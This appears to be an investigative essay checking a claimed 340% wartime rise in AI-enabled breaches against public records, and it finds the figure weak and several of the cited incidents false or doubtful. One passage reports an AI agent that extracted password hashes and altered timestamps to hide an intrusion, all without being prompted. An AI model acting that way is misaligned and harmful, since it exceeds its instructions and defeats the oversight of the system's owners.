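# The claim that AI-enabled breaches rose 340% during the Iran war

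## What was claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

On 31 March 2026 the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times reported, in *Billions of dollars at stake* (2026), that breaches of computer systems by attackers using artificial intelligence (AI) had risen 340% in six months. It said the rise had sped up on 28 February, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and quoted a digital forensic study (an examination of the traces intruders leave in computer systems) by the Rayad Group, a company based in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). There is good evidence that attackers use AI more than they did a year or two ago, but the evidence for a 340% rise in six months is very weak, because the newspaper gave no count of breaches behind the number and two large industry reports from the same year show far slower growth.

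One of those reports came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which found that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. Palmer covered the finding in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026), five weeks before the Dubai article appeared. In July, IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, a share 56% higher than the year before, which implies about one in six in 2025. CrowdStrike reported on attacks and IBM on a share of breaches, so neither measured exactly what the newspaper described, but a 340% rise in six months is much larger than either increase.

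### The war in outline

The declared aims of the 28 February strikes were to change the regime in Iran and to hit its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Iran struck back at Israel, at US bases in the region, and at military and civilian sites in Arab states. It took less than three hours to hit its neighbours in the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Arab monarchies that includes the UAE, according to Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi in *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*. On 11 March the UN Security Council passed a resolution demanding that Iran and its proxies stop attacking Arab states. A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April, but it did not hold, and six months after the first strikes the two sides were not talking, according to the House of Commons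 Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

The article appeared 31 days into the war, in a city that Iranian missiles and drones had already hit. Six months before 31 March is around the start of October 2025, so roughly five of the six months fell before the first strike. Someone who saw only the headline, with its surge "amid" the war, would miss this, though the newspaper acknowledged in the text that the "cyberwarfare did not happen overnight or just last month".

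### Who said what

The article contains several numbers, and they do not all have the same origin.

| Statement | Whose words | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled breaches rose 340% in six months, and faster from 28 February | The newspaper's own | None |
| Large multinationals lose an average of $7.2 million per breach, up 48% in 18 months | Quotation from the Rayad study | Rayad Group |
| AI-enabled intrusions go undetected for a median of 387 days | Same quotation | Rayad Group |
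| Breaches cost more than $52 billion worldwide in 2025 | The newspaper's own | "Studies", unnamed |
| That cost could reach $78 billion in 2026 | The newspaper's own | "Projections", unnamed |

The newspaper gives the 340% figure without quotation marks or attribution. It does not state which countries or industries the figure covers, how many organisations it is based on, or who did the counting. The headline refers to "cyberattacks", but the text refers to breaches. The quotation from the Rayad study comes directly after the figure, so someone reading at normal speed will attribute the figure to the study too. The figure quite possibly did come from the Rayad Group, whose study the newspaper had, but the newspaper does not say so.

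The quotation combines figures for two different groups of breaches. The $7.2 million loss is an average for breaches at large multinationals, whether or not the attacker used AI. The 48% increase implies that this average was about $4.9 million in the autumn of 2024. The 387 days apply to AI-enabled intrusions at victims of unspecified size. The reported rise in worldwide costs, from $52 billion to $78 billion, is 50% in one year and covers breaches in general. The newspaper added that the total "could go even higher" because of the conflict.

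Khaleej Times asserted the link between AI-enabled attacks and the war itself, and also quoted Rayad Kamal Ayub, whom it introduced as a cybersecurity expert. Ayub said the conflict had "catalysed the wholesale weaponisation of AI" by states and criminals alike. Ayub also described deepfakes that defeat identity checks, AI-written exploits for previously unknown software flaws, and malware that changes itself as it runs, and said that such things were "happening daily". Ayub's quoted remarks give no figures for the number or growth of such attacks. The article did not mention Ayub's position, but a month later the newspaper's *How AI is boosting cybercrime and why enterprises are not keeping pace* (2026) identified Ayub as managing director of the Rayad Group. The study and the expert comment therefore come from the same company. The rest of the 31 March article lists five incidents, dated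 from November 2025 to March 2026, and gives advice to businesses.

Later writers changed the claim as they repeated it. The blog Code Mastery Centre, in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), credited the Rayad study with the 340% as well as the loss and the 387 days. The figure appeared again in coverage of a guide to staying safe online during crises, which an Abu Dhabi government agency issued in May. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in a story from the news agency The Media Line, cited unnamed experts for a 340% increase "in the region" over the six months before May 2026. That version moves the period forward by a month and adds a region, although the original newspaper report placed none of its five incidents in the Gulf. AcademicJobs, in *UAE Sounds Alarm on Iran's AI-Enhanced Cyber Onslaught* (2026), attributed the figure to the newspaper Gulf News and referred to "threats" instead of breaches.

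The figure appears under the names of a newspaper, a forensic firm, a group of experts and a second newspaper. These are far more likely to be copies of one number than independent confirmation of it, since none of the later writers gave a count, a method or a new document.

### Attempts, intrusions and breaches

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using the word "attack" for events of very different severity. Suppose a stranger tries a list of stolen passwords on a hospital's login page. If every password fails, the hospital has recorded an attack attempt, meaning a hostile probe, message or connection that a defender logs whether or not it gets in. If one password works and lets the stranger into the booking system, that is an intrusion, meaning unauthorised access. If the stranger then copies, publishes or wipes the patients' records, the intrusion has become a breach.

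The war produced examples of attempts, intrusions and breaches. On 1 April, the day after the 340% article, Khaleej Times' *Iran 'weaponises ChatGPT' as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026) reported a statement by Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, that daily attacks on the country had risen from about 200,000 to about 600,000 since the war began. Nearly all of these must be attempts, because no country suffers 600,000 breaches a day, though the newspaper listed data breaches among the incidents in the total. The World Economic Forum (2026) listed several intrusions, including the hacking of BadeSaba, a religious calendar app, to show messages to its users. The same list includes a breach in which Iran-linked hackers reportedly seized company data from Stryker, a large American maker of medical devices.

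Attempted attacks can rise without a rise in breaches, because automated tools can easily send many more probes and a well-maintained system will block them. Security Boulevard's *Cyberattacks Spike 245% in the Two Weeks After the Start of War* (2026) uses "cyberattacks" loosely, to mean connection attempts logged by Akamai, a company that carries and filters internet traffic. Two days before the 340% article, Fortune (2026) described Iran-linked groups as turning to high-volume, low-impact attacks. The distinction matters for the 340% figure, which the article's headline applies to attacks and its text applies to breaches. A war could plausibly cause attempts to more than quadruple, but breaches would more than quadruple only if defences had failed on a large scale.

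### What counts as AI-enabled

An attack is AI-enabled if the attacker used AI for some part of the work, but sources differ on how large that part must be. The loosest definition includes a criminal using a chatbot to polish a phishing email, which is a message meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. By that definition, AI-enabled attacks are already common. The software company Kaseya, which Khaleej Times cited in May, found AI-generated content in 83% of phishing campaigns.

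At the other end, an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions by itself, does the intruder's hands-on work. Check Point Research (2026) described an operation in which a model with full administrative control of a civil registry server extracted the file of scrambled passwords and altered timestamps that might have revealed the intrusion, without being prompted to do either. In another case Check Point reviewed, called Bissa Scanner, a scanning platform broke into more than 900 systems, while AI tools supported the operator but did not carry out the break-ins. Attackers have also used AI for most kinds of work between polishing an email and acting inside a server. DiMolfetta reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) that by July researchers had found AI being used to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

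The choice of threshold can affect the result more than any change in attackers' behavior. The International Business Times reported in October that criminals had used AI in 84% of their attacks (*The Vast Majority of Cyber Attacks Now Involve AI, Report Shows*, 2026), while IBM had found in July that one in four breaches involved AI. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of attacks and the second is a share of breaches. But an analyst who counted narrowly in one period and broadly in the next could record more than a threefold rise even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

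Victims, too, often cannot tell whether attackers used AI, because a fluent email doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Middle East AI News' *IBM* (2026) reports that among the Middle Eastern organisations in the IBM survey, 26% of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and a further 11% of respondents could not confirm whether the attackers had used AI. Better forensic tools could show that some of these unknown cases were AI-enabled, which would raise the count even if attackers used AI no more than before.

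### Dwell time

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder getting into a network and being detected. Analysts usually give the median, the value with half of the cases below it and half above, because a few intruders who stay for years would raise the average. A median of 387 days is very long. An intruder discovered on the day the article appeared, after 387 days in the network, would have got in on 9 March 2025, almost a year before the war.

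Dwell time is easy to confuse with breakout time, which is the time from an intruder's entry to the first move onto another machine in the same network. In May, Ayub cited CrowdStrike's breakout figure of about 29 minutes. A short breakout time is compatible with a long dwell time, since an intruder may spread within half an hour and then stay hidden for months.

### What a rise of 340% means

A rise of 340% means there are 4.4 times as many breaches as before, because the increase is added to the original number. If there were 100 breaches before, there are now 440. Growth from 100 to 340 would be a rise of 240%. People also often confuse "times as many" with the percentage rise when the numbers are smaller. The UAE's daily count tripled, which is a rise of 200%, not 300%.

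A percentage increase also needs a baseline, the earlier count or period it is measured against. Going from 5 breaches to 22 is a rise of 340%, and so is going from 5,000 to 22,000. A firm that investigates a handful of cases could go from 5 to 22 after taking on a few new clients. Khaleej Times did not report either the earlier or the later number.

The claim also did not specify which periods it compared. Breaches that "have surged 340 per cent in the past six months" could mean that March 2026 had 4.4 times as many as September 2025, or that the six months to March had 4.4 times as many as the previous six months. If the comparison is between single months, one exceptional month, such as the first month of a war, could produce the whole rise. If it is between half-years, breaches must have averaged 4.4 times their earlier level from October to March, although the war had not begun for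 the first five of those months.

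## The study behind the figure, and whether its numbers fit together

Very little public information is available about the Rayad Group. Khaleej Times described it as based in Dubai in its May article. The company shares a name with its managing director, Rayad Kamal Ayub, so he probably founded or owns it. Neither newspaper article gives its size, age, clients or services.

The company does not appear to have published the study. Twelve web and news searches for the company, Ayub, the study and its figures found no report, method, dataset or company website. The only pages they found about the company were the two newspaper articles and the blog post by Code Mastery Centre. That post described the study as "published by the Khaleej Times", but the newspaper printed only one sentence from it, with no title, date or link. The study may well exist, perhaps as a private report for clients or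 a note to journalists, but readers can't check it without a public copy.

Ayub had a good chance to mention the study again in May, when Khaleej Times interviewed him about AI and cybercrime. He cited a 44% rise in attacks on public-facing applications, reported by IBM's X-Force team, and live attacks on Flowise, a tool for building AI software, reported by the research firm VulnCheck. The article contains nothing from his own company's study. This is weak evidence, because a journalist may have cut the reference, but a firm that had just measured a more than fourfold rise in AI-enabled breaches would normally want to mention it.

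### What a reader would need in order to check it

To test the 340% figure, a reader would need at least this much from whoever did the counting:

- The organisations covered, and whether they were the same ones in both periods.
- The number of breaches in each period.
- The baseline, and the date that decides which period a breach belongs to. Every breach has a date of entry and a date of detection, and these can be more than a year apart.
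- The test for AI use: which traces persuaded the investigators that an attacker had used AI, and whether they applied the same test in both periods.

Khaleej Times printed none of this. It did print Ayub's advice that companies immediately adopt three kinds of defence: "zero-trust architecture", in which a network checks every request, even from a user who has already logged in; AI software that learns how each user normally behaves and flags departures; and continuous identity checks. Ayub also told companies that the security architecture that protected them 18 months ago was "completely obsolete". Security firms sell products for all three kinds of defence and would benefit if companies believed this.

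The advice is fairly ordinary, and a commercial interest doesn't make a number false. CrowdStrike and IBM also sell security, and the whole field relies on data from such companies. But CrowdStrike and IBM publish reports under their own names, which outsiders can read and criticise. For the Rayad study, readers must rely on one sentence from a company that may have an interest in alarming them.

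### How much of the rise the war could explain

Even without the study, we can ask what would have to be true for the 340% figure to be right. Suppose attackers caused 100 AI-enabled breaches a month before the rise began. The table shows what February and March 2026 would have looked like under different readings of "in the past six months".

| Periods compared | How the rise happened | Breaches in February | Breaches in March |
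|---|---|---|---|
| March with the previous September | Steady monthly growth | 344 | 440 |
| March with the previous September | No growth until the war | 100 | 440 |
| Six months to March with the six before | One jump in October, then level | 440 | 440 |
| Six months to March with the six before | Steady monthly growth | 632 | 914 |
| Six months to March with the six before | No growth until the war | 100 | 2,140 |

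To match the first row, the monthly count would have to grow about 28% a month, because 1.28 to the sixth power is about 4.4. At that rate, the count would already have risen 244% by February, out of a total rise of 340%, so more than 70% of the increase would have come before the first strike on Iran.

The last row assumes that the war caused the whole increase. The earlier half-year had 600 breaches, so the later one needs 4.4 times as many, or 2,640. At the old rate, the five months from October to February account for only 500 of these. The other 2,140 must have happened in March, which is about 21 times the old monthly number. If anything, the true multiple would be higher, because the newspaper put the article online at six in the morning on 31 March, and the Rayad Group needed some time to count and analyse its cases. If the data ended on 15 March, breaches would have had to occur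 at roughly 42 times the old rate during about two weeks of war.

The second row best supports the idea that the war caused the surge, since it requires only that March had 4.4 times the breaches of a normal month. But in that case nothing changed for five of the six months, and it would be odd to say the rise took six months. It would also contradict the newspaper's remark that the trend was more than a month old. So either most of the rise came before the war, or March 2026 was an extraordinary month, which the newspaper did not say.

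Growth of 28% a month would multiply the number of breaches by 19 in a year. CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year works out at about 6% a month. Such fast growth is quite possible when hardly any attackers have used a tool before, but AI-enabled breaches were no longer rare by the autumn of 2025. If the one-in-six share implied by IBM's figures had grown to 4.4 times its size while the total number of breaches stayed level, attackers would have used AI in more than 70% of malicious breaches by March 2026, nearly three times the share IBM found.

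Such growth would be much easier to explain if the caseload was small, such as one that went from 5 to 22. Chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large if the cases were unrelated, but the true size of the rise would be very uncertain. With those counts, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 1.6 to about 15 times the earlier rate. Cases are often related, which widens the margin further. One criminal group may attack several clients through the same software flaw, or one new contract may bring in a dozen old incidents. The counts are the most important thing the newspaper left out, because with 5,000 and 22,000 cases the margin of error would be negligible.

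### Whether a median of 387 days fits a wartime surge

The dwell time figure creates a separate problem. If the reported median is right, at least half of the AI-enabled intrusions in the sample lasted 387 days or more. Those intrusions must have begun by 9 March 2025 for investigators to have found them by 31 March 2026. An intrusion that began after the war started on 28 February could have lasted at most 31 days by the time the article appeared. Even one that began on 1 October 2025, at the start of the six months, could have lasted only 181 days, so every intrusion that began during the reported surge lowers the median.

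The numbers are hardest to reconcile if the war caused the rise. In the last row of the table, March accounts for 2,140 of the 2,640 breaches in the half-year, or 81%. If attackers had begun those intrusions in March, four out of five of the half-year's breaches would have lasted a month or less, and the median would be at most 31 days. For the median to reach 387 days, at least 1,320 intrusions must have been more than a year old when investigators found them. The previous half-year had only 600 breaches of any age, so discoveries of very old intrusions alone would have had to more than double.

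Khaleej Times nevertheless opened its article by saying that the spread of AI weapons during the war was driving dwell times to "historic extremes". New attacks could not have lengthened dwell times that much in a month. The newspaper also gave much shorter durations for three of its own five examples: 11 days for an attack on European energy facilities, 92 for one on a health insurer and 127 for one on drug research. Three notorious cases cannot disprove a median of 387 days, but each lasted less than a third as long.

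The 387 days and the 340% rise could both be true in several ways, most simply if they describe different sets of cases. The Rayad Group might have calculated the 387-day median from investigations it finished in 2025, and someone might have counted recent breaches separately. This seems the most likely explanation if both numbers are sound, and it would remove the contradiction. It would also mean that the 387 days had nothing to do with the war.

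The war may also have made companies search harder for intruders. After missiles began to fall on the Gulf, a bank in Dubai might well have hired investigators to search its network, and they might have found an intruder who had been there since 2024. If many companies did the same, the number of detected breaches and the median dwell time would rise together. But the surge would then be in discoveries, and most of the break-ins would have happened long before. The investigators would also have had to show that an intruder used AI more than a year earlier, which is difficult because many organisations delete detailed logs within a year.

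Attackers might also have used the war to exploit access they already had. A state can break into a company in peacetime, stay quiet, and steal or wipe its data when fighting starts. There is some evidence of such preparation. A bulletin from ADGM, the financial centre in Abu Dhabi, described a campaign in early February 2026 in which the Iranian espionage group MuddyWater used two families of malware to gain lasting access to its victims' systems. But an intruder who got in on 1 February had been there only 58 days by the end of March. Existing access could explain the median only if attackers had gained it on a large scale by March 2025.

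Finally, the 387 days may include the time taken to shut the intruder out after detection, as figures in breach reports often do. For example, SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives IBM's average of 247 days, with 183 to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The sentence from the Rayad study uses the word "undetected", which rules this out if the wording is accurate, but a company or newspaper could have badly shortened a longer explanation.

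### Average losses and the trouble with small samples

The study's average loss of $7.2 million per breach is not surprising, as IBM put the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million. The reported 48% increase in 18 months is harder to assess, because a single very expensive breach can greatly change an average.

Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) is the classic account of this problem. The two Microsoft researchers imagined a survey of 1,000 people in which one person claims to have lost $50,000 to cybercrime and nobody else reports a loss. That one answer adds $50 to the average, which becomes a national loss of $10 billion when multiplied across a population of 200 million. If the person misremembered or lied, the whole $10 billion is fictional.

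They argued that three features of cybercrime make such errors likely. Losses are very concentrated, so a sample that represents the population well may include only one or two of the people who lost the most. Mistakes also tend to push the average up, since a respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. Where few people are victims, a small number of false answers can outweigh all the true ones. In a US government survey of identity theft in 2006, the organisers threw out two of about 5,000 responses. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated national loss, roughly tripling it.

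The same thing could easily happen with breaches at multinationals. Suppose the Rayad Group had 20 breaches in its sample. If 19 of them still cost the earlier average of about $4.9 million and one cost $52 million, the new average would be $7.2 million. One breach would account for the whole increase, and the typical company would have lost no more than before. The median loss would have shown this, but the published sentence from the Rayad study gives a median only for dwell time. Florêncio and Herley complained that most cybercrime surveys leave out the median loss.

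Their criticism applies to some of the article's numbers more than others. They were writing about surveys that ask people what they lost, whereas the newspaper described the Rayad study as forensic, which suggests that investigators examined the cases themselves. That should reduce errors from lying and bad memory, though investigators still have to take many costs from the client's own accounts. The 387-day figure is a median, which a few extreme cases would barely affect. The 340% rise depends on a count, which one huge loss cannot distort, but it could be unreliable if there were few cases or if investigators misjudged whether attackers used AI.

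Other specialists largely accepted the criticism. Adam Shostack, a colleague of Florêncio and Herley, replied to them in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011) and quoted their verdict on such surveys, that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Shostack had already written in a book that security surveys were too flawed to serve as evidence, and argued only for "a small exception".

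### The case for trusting a private study

The best defence of the Rayad Group is that forensic firms see things other people can't. A company that calls in investigators after a breach usually wants secrecy, and may fear lawsuits, regulators or a fall in its share price. In a country under missile attack, the government may want secrecy too. A firm in Dubai could plausibly have seen a wave of breaches that American companies missed and no victim announced.

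This is a good reason for the Rayad Group not to name its clients or release their logs, and perhaps to be vague about their industries. But it does not justify leaving out the number of cases, the dates or the definition of an AI-enabled breach. The group could write, for example, "we investigated 22 AI-enabled breaches in the six months to March, compared with 5 in the six months before" without identifying anyone.

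Confidential data also cannot support a claim about the world at large. A forensic firm knows only about the organisations that hired it, which did so because they suspected something had gone wrong. Its caseload depends on its reputation, its prices and how worried its customers are, as well as on what attackers do. Khaleej Times described a surge in AI-enabled breaches without limiting it to any place or group of clients. If the 340% figure came from a forensic firm's caseload, the newspaper should have called it a rise in one company's cases.

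Other investigators with private data may also disagree. In late 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, a professional incident responder, used the same kind of evidence to argue that AI had hardly changed how ransomware gangs break into systems. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that any serious incident-response company would name the "classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. His remark is a year old and concerns only ransomware, but it shows why one investigator's private experience cannot settle the matter.

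### The 80% figure that MIT Sloan withdrew

Beaumont was responding to a study with a similar headline. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells security software, and one of them was its co-founder.

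The study looked much stronger than anything the Rayad Group has made public. Siegel and colleagues reported 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024, and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that used AI. They also included a table of attacks by eight of these groups. LockBit had the most with 815, followed by RansomHub with 548 and Akira with 314.

The eight numbers in the table add up to exactly 2,272, so the authors counted every attack by these eight groups as an AI attack. An attack counted even if it showed no sign of AI, as long as they believed the group used AI for something. If a gang with 815 attacks had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all 815 would count. In the executive summary, the authors made the stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

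The evidence that the groups used AI was also thin. The authors cited one source for each of the eight groups. For four of them, which together made up three quarters of the supposed AI attacks, the source was a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Beaumont objected that CISA had never mentioned AI. Only two of the eight sources have AI in their titles. One, on Akira, was a prediction about attacks in 2025, after the period of the study. The other was a Check Point report on FunkSec, a group that accounted for 74 attacks. Counting only FunkSec's attacks would reduce the AI share of the 2,811 incidents from 80.83% to 2.6%.

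Siegel and colleagues also made plainer mistakes. They described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread using ordinary, fixed code. They gave BlackBasta 189 attacks and ALPHV/BlackCat 155 in the text, then swapped the two numbers in the table. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, Beaumont complained that they also treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI.

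The figure spread widely before anyone challenged it successfully. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post whose title put the share of ransomware attacks using AI at 80%. Then Beaumont and another well-known researcher, Marcus Hutchins, publicly ridiculed the work, and by November MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported. The school also gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

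None of this proves that the Rayad Group made the same mistake, but it shows how easily a definition can produce a startling number, even in a famous university's study of thousands of real incidents. If the Rayad Group labelled breaches by attacker, it could have recorded a large rise by adding one busy gang to its list of AI users in the autumn of 2025. Critics could find the fault in the MIT paper because its table and sources were published, but they haven't been able to check the Rayad study in the same way.

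## The five incidents offered as proof, checked against public records

Khaleej Times called its five incidents the "most notorious cyberattacks in the past six months". Unlike the 340% figure, readers can check these incidents against public records. DarkSword is a real attack tool, but the article gets most of the important facts about it wrong. The European blackout almost certainly never happened. The UnitedHealth breach very probably did not happen as described, and the JPMorgan fraud is doubtful. The article describes the theft of drug research too vaguely to judge.

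Five large incidents can't establish a rate of growth, so even an accurate list would not show that breaches rose 340%. It would also do little to connect AI-enabled attacks with the war. Four of the five incidents are dated before 28 February, attackers had been using DarkSword since November, and the newspaper didn't blame Iran for any of the five. The newspaper also didn't credit the list to the Rayad Group, so mistakes in the list count against the newspaper's reporting more than against the company's study.

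### How much a missing record proves

The absence of records is almost conclusive evidence against an event that would certainly have left some, but very weak evidence against one that probably wouldn't have left any.

Suppose someone trusts the newspaper enough to think each incident is 90% likely to be real, which is odds of 9 to 1. A blackout affecting 14 million people would produce thousands of news stories, so if it had happened, the chance of a search finding nothing would be at most one in 1,000. Multiplying the 9-to-1 odds by that chance gives odds of at most 9 to 1,000, so the probability that the blackout happened falls from 90% to less than 1%.

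Suppose the claim is that a drug company had research data stolen and told nobody. Such a theft might have an 80% chance of leaving no public trace, so finding nothing would lower the probability that it happened only from 90% to 88%.

A few web searches found no report of TitanStrike, PharmaSiphon or the alleged UnitedHealth and JPMorgan incidents. That is enough to rule out a blackout, which would have been widely reported. Stricter checks for a company's disclosure are the US health department's public list of breaches and the filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

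### DarkSword, March 2026

According to Khaleej Times, DarkSword was an "AI-driven intrusion" that attacked companies' Windows computers and iPhones. Generative AI models supposedly designed an attack for each device, changed the servers that controlled the malware faster than defenders could respond, and planned its spread through networks. The newspaper reported more than 62,000 compromised devices in North America and Europe, and losses of more than $1 billion.

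An attack like that should prompt technical reports from security companies, and three companies published reports on DarkSword on 18 March. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an exploit kit, a ready-made set of tools for breaking into devices through flaws in their software. DarkSword combined six flaws to take full control of an iPhone when its owner opened a malicious web page. Google had seen several unconnected customers use it since at least November 2025. One group targeted people in Saudi Arabia with a website that imitated Snapchat. Google linked the attacks in Turkey and Malaysia to PARS Defense, a Turkish company that sells surveillance tools. A suspected Russian espionage group planted the kit on Ukrainian websites.

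The other two reports came from mobile security firms that had worked with Google on the investigation. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) identified two of the Ukrainian websites, which belonged to an administrative appeal court and a news agency covering the Donbas region. iVerify (2026) estimated how many phones were still running vulnerable software. Together, the three reports contradict most of the newspaper's account.

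| Point | Newspaper's account | Researchers' finding | Source of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices attacked | Windows computers and iPhones | iPhones | Lookout |
| First known use | March 2026 | November 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Location of targets | North America and Europe | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Role of AI | Designed and ran the attack | Probably helped someone write part of the code | Lookout |
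| Control server | AI kept changing it | One fixed address in the code | Lookout |
| Scale | More than 62,000 devices compromised | Up to 270 million devices vulnerable | iVerify |

The newspaper was partly right about the location, since Ukraine is in Europe, but much less accurate about how the attack worked. DarkSword picked from a handful of prewritten files according to the phone's software version, rather than creating anything new for each phone. Google's researchers found that one release had a bug that made it send the same file to every phone. The kit varied between attackers because, according to Google's explanation quoted in SecurityWeek, each of them had taken the developers' basic code and "made tweaks to fit their own needs".

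DarkSword is also a poor example for an article about intruders who stay hidden for a median of 387 days. Lookout found that it copied messages, passwords, photos and cryptocurrency wallets, deleted its own files and shut down, probably within minutes, rather than staying in a network and selecting its next step.

Some evidence suggests that AI was used to help make the kit. Lookout's researchers noticed that the web page that received the stolen data had a folder emoji in its heading and a checkmark symbol, which chatbots often add when they write code. Patterns in the malware also suggested that a language model had written some of it. The researchers thought the Russian group probably had little experience with phone attacks and may have used AI to add features to a kit it had bought, though an earlier owner could have added them. The evidence is modest, since people use emojis too, but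 AI involvement is plausible. DarkSword would qualify as AI-enabled under the loosest definition of the term.

The newspaper's version may have grown out of this finding. Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, told clients on 23 March that there was evidence of AI-assisted design. Eight days later the newspaper described malware that AI was steering in real time. Retelling could have turned a few signs of AI-written code into a story about an AI-driven attack, but there is no evidence that this happened.

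iVerify gave another reason for doubt in an article on leaked iPhone attack tools. It argued that AI had made it much easier to find flaws in iPhone software, but had not yet done the same for turning those flaws into working attacks. The newspaper described malware that did the harder job automatically, on each new device.

It is unclear where the figures of 62,000 devices and $1 billion came from. They work out to about $16,000 per device, which is a lot for a stolen set of phone data unless many of the victims held cryptocurrency. iVerify's 270 million counts the phones that attackers could have broken into and doesn't measure how many they did. The number of victims may still have been large. Someone later put a newer version of the kit on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and TechNadu's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* reported that using it took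 no special expertise. Criminals could have used the leaked copy against thousands of Americans without those attacks appearing in the reports of 18 March. They would still have needed different tools to attack Windows.

### The European blackout, February 2026

Khaleej Times reported the second and most dramatic incident, in which state-linked attackers "crippled critical energy infrastructure across Europe" on 14 February. It said they got into the control systems of 47 facilities in Germany, France and the Netherlands by impersonating energy regulators on live deepfake video. Malware called TitanStrike reportedly monitored the facilities for 11 days and then attacked them all at once, leaving 14 million people without power for up to 72 hours. The newspaper put the direct damage at $847 million and the wider losses at more than $3.2 billion. It quoted a "renowned cybersecurity expert",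 Dr Sarah Chen, on the quality of the deepfakes, but didn't name her employer.

Fourteen million people is more than three-quarters of the population of the Netherlands, which is about 18 million. If that many people in western Europe had lost power for up to three days, trains would have stopped, hospitals would have run on generators and some people would probably have died. Grid operators, governments and news agencies would have reported the outage within the hour, and engineers would still be publishing studies of it.

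CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, publishes a monthly digest of public reports. Its *Cyber Brief (February 2026)* (2026) drew on 303 reports and does not mention a blackout or TitanStrike. Under "Disruption & destruction", it lists two incidents in Europe. An attack flooded Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, with junk traffic and knocked out its website and travel app. A ransomware attack on Conpet, which operates oil pipelines in Romania, took down its website and some office systems but did not affect the equipment that runs the pipelines.

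The article's dates are slightly ambiguous, because the 11 days could have ended on 14 February or begun then. Either way, the power would have failed by 25 February, before CERT-EU published its digest on 2 March. The digest covers the three countries in question, including the theft of customer records from a Dutch telecom company and a breach of France's national register of bank accounts. It also includes an AI-assisted break-in to a cloud computing account.

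Ordinary news coverage also suggests that there was no blackout. On 18 February, four days after the alleged attack, the German broadcaster DW published *Deutsche Bahn says cyberattack hit ticket and info systems* (Connor, 2026), which drew on two news agencies. It would be very strange for international media to cover trouble with train tickets in Germany and ignore a blackout there in the same week.

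A real blackout in Berlin that winter left plenty of records. Computer Weekly reported that on 3 January, anarchists burned through cables connected to a power station in the south-west of the city, cutting off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. They said they were protesting against the energy demands of AI, among other things. The grid operator published the numbers. Within a week there were calls for the mayor to resign and the opposition was planning an inquiry, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Assuming two people per household, the alleged February blackout would have affected more than 150 times as many people.

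There was also a real cyberattack on energy sites in the same six months, which the newspaper left out of its list. On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to disrupt the Polish power grid, but supply continued. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) classed the attack as severe and found that defenders had stopped it before it affected the wider system. A German foreign policy institute published the paper within about two months of the attack.

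Governments also respond to such attacks. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reported that the EU had imposed asset freezes and travel bans on nine people and four organisations over Russian cyber sabotage in Europe, whose targets included power grids. If a state had blacked out parts of three EU countries, we would expect at least as strong a response.

The blackout the newspaper described, which would have been one of the worst in European history, did not happen. The missing records do not rule out a much smaller incident, in which attackers used deepfakes to get into a few energy companies in February without cutting off anyone's power, and the companies kept quiet.

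### UnitedHealth, January 2026

The third incident concerns UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. Khaleej Times reported that on 9 January the company revealed "the largest healthcare data breach on record", which exposed personal information about 89 million patients. It said the attackers had got in the previous October by credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from one website on many others), had used AI to imitate real users' habits, and had gone unnoticed for 92 days. The newspaper gave the cost in a heading as $438 million, or about $5 per patient, but did not explain the figure in the text.

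A breach of 89 million people would not have been the largest on record, because UnitedHealth had already had a larger one. In February 2024, a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical payments. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* gives the final number of people affected as about 192.7 million, more than twice the number in the article. The *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American group that tracks breaches, was published 20 days after the alleged announcement and still called Change Healthcare's the largest healthcare breach ever recorded.

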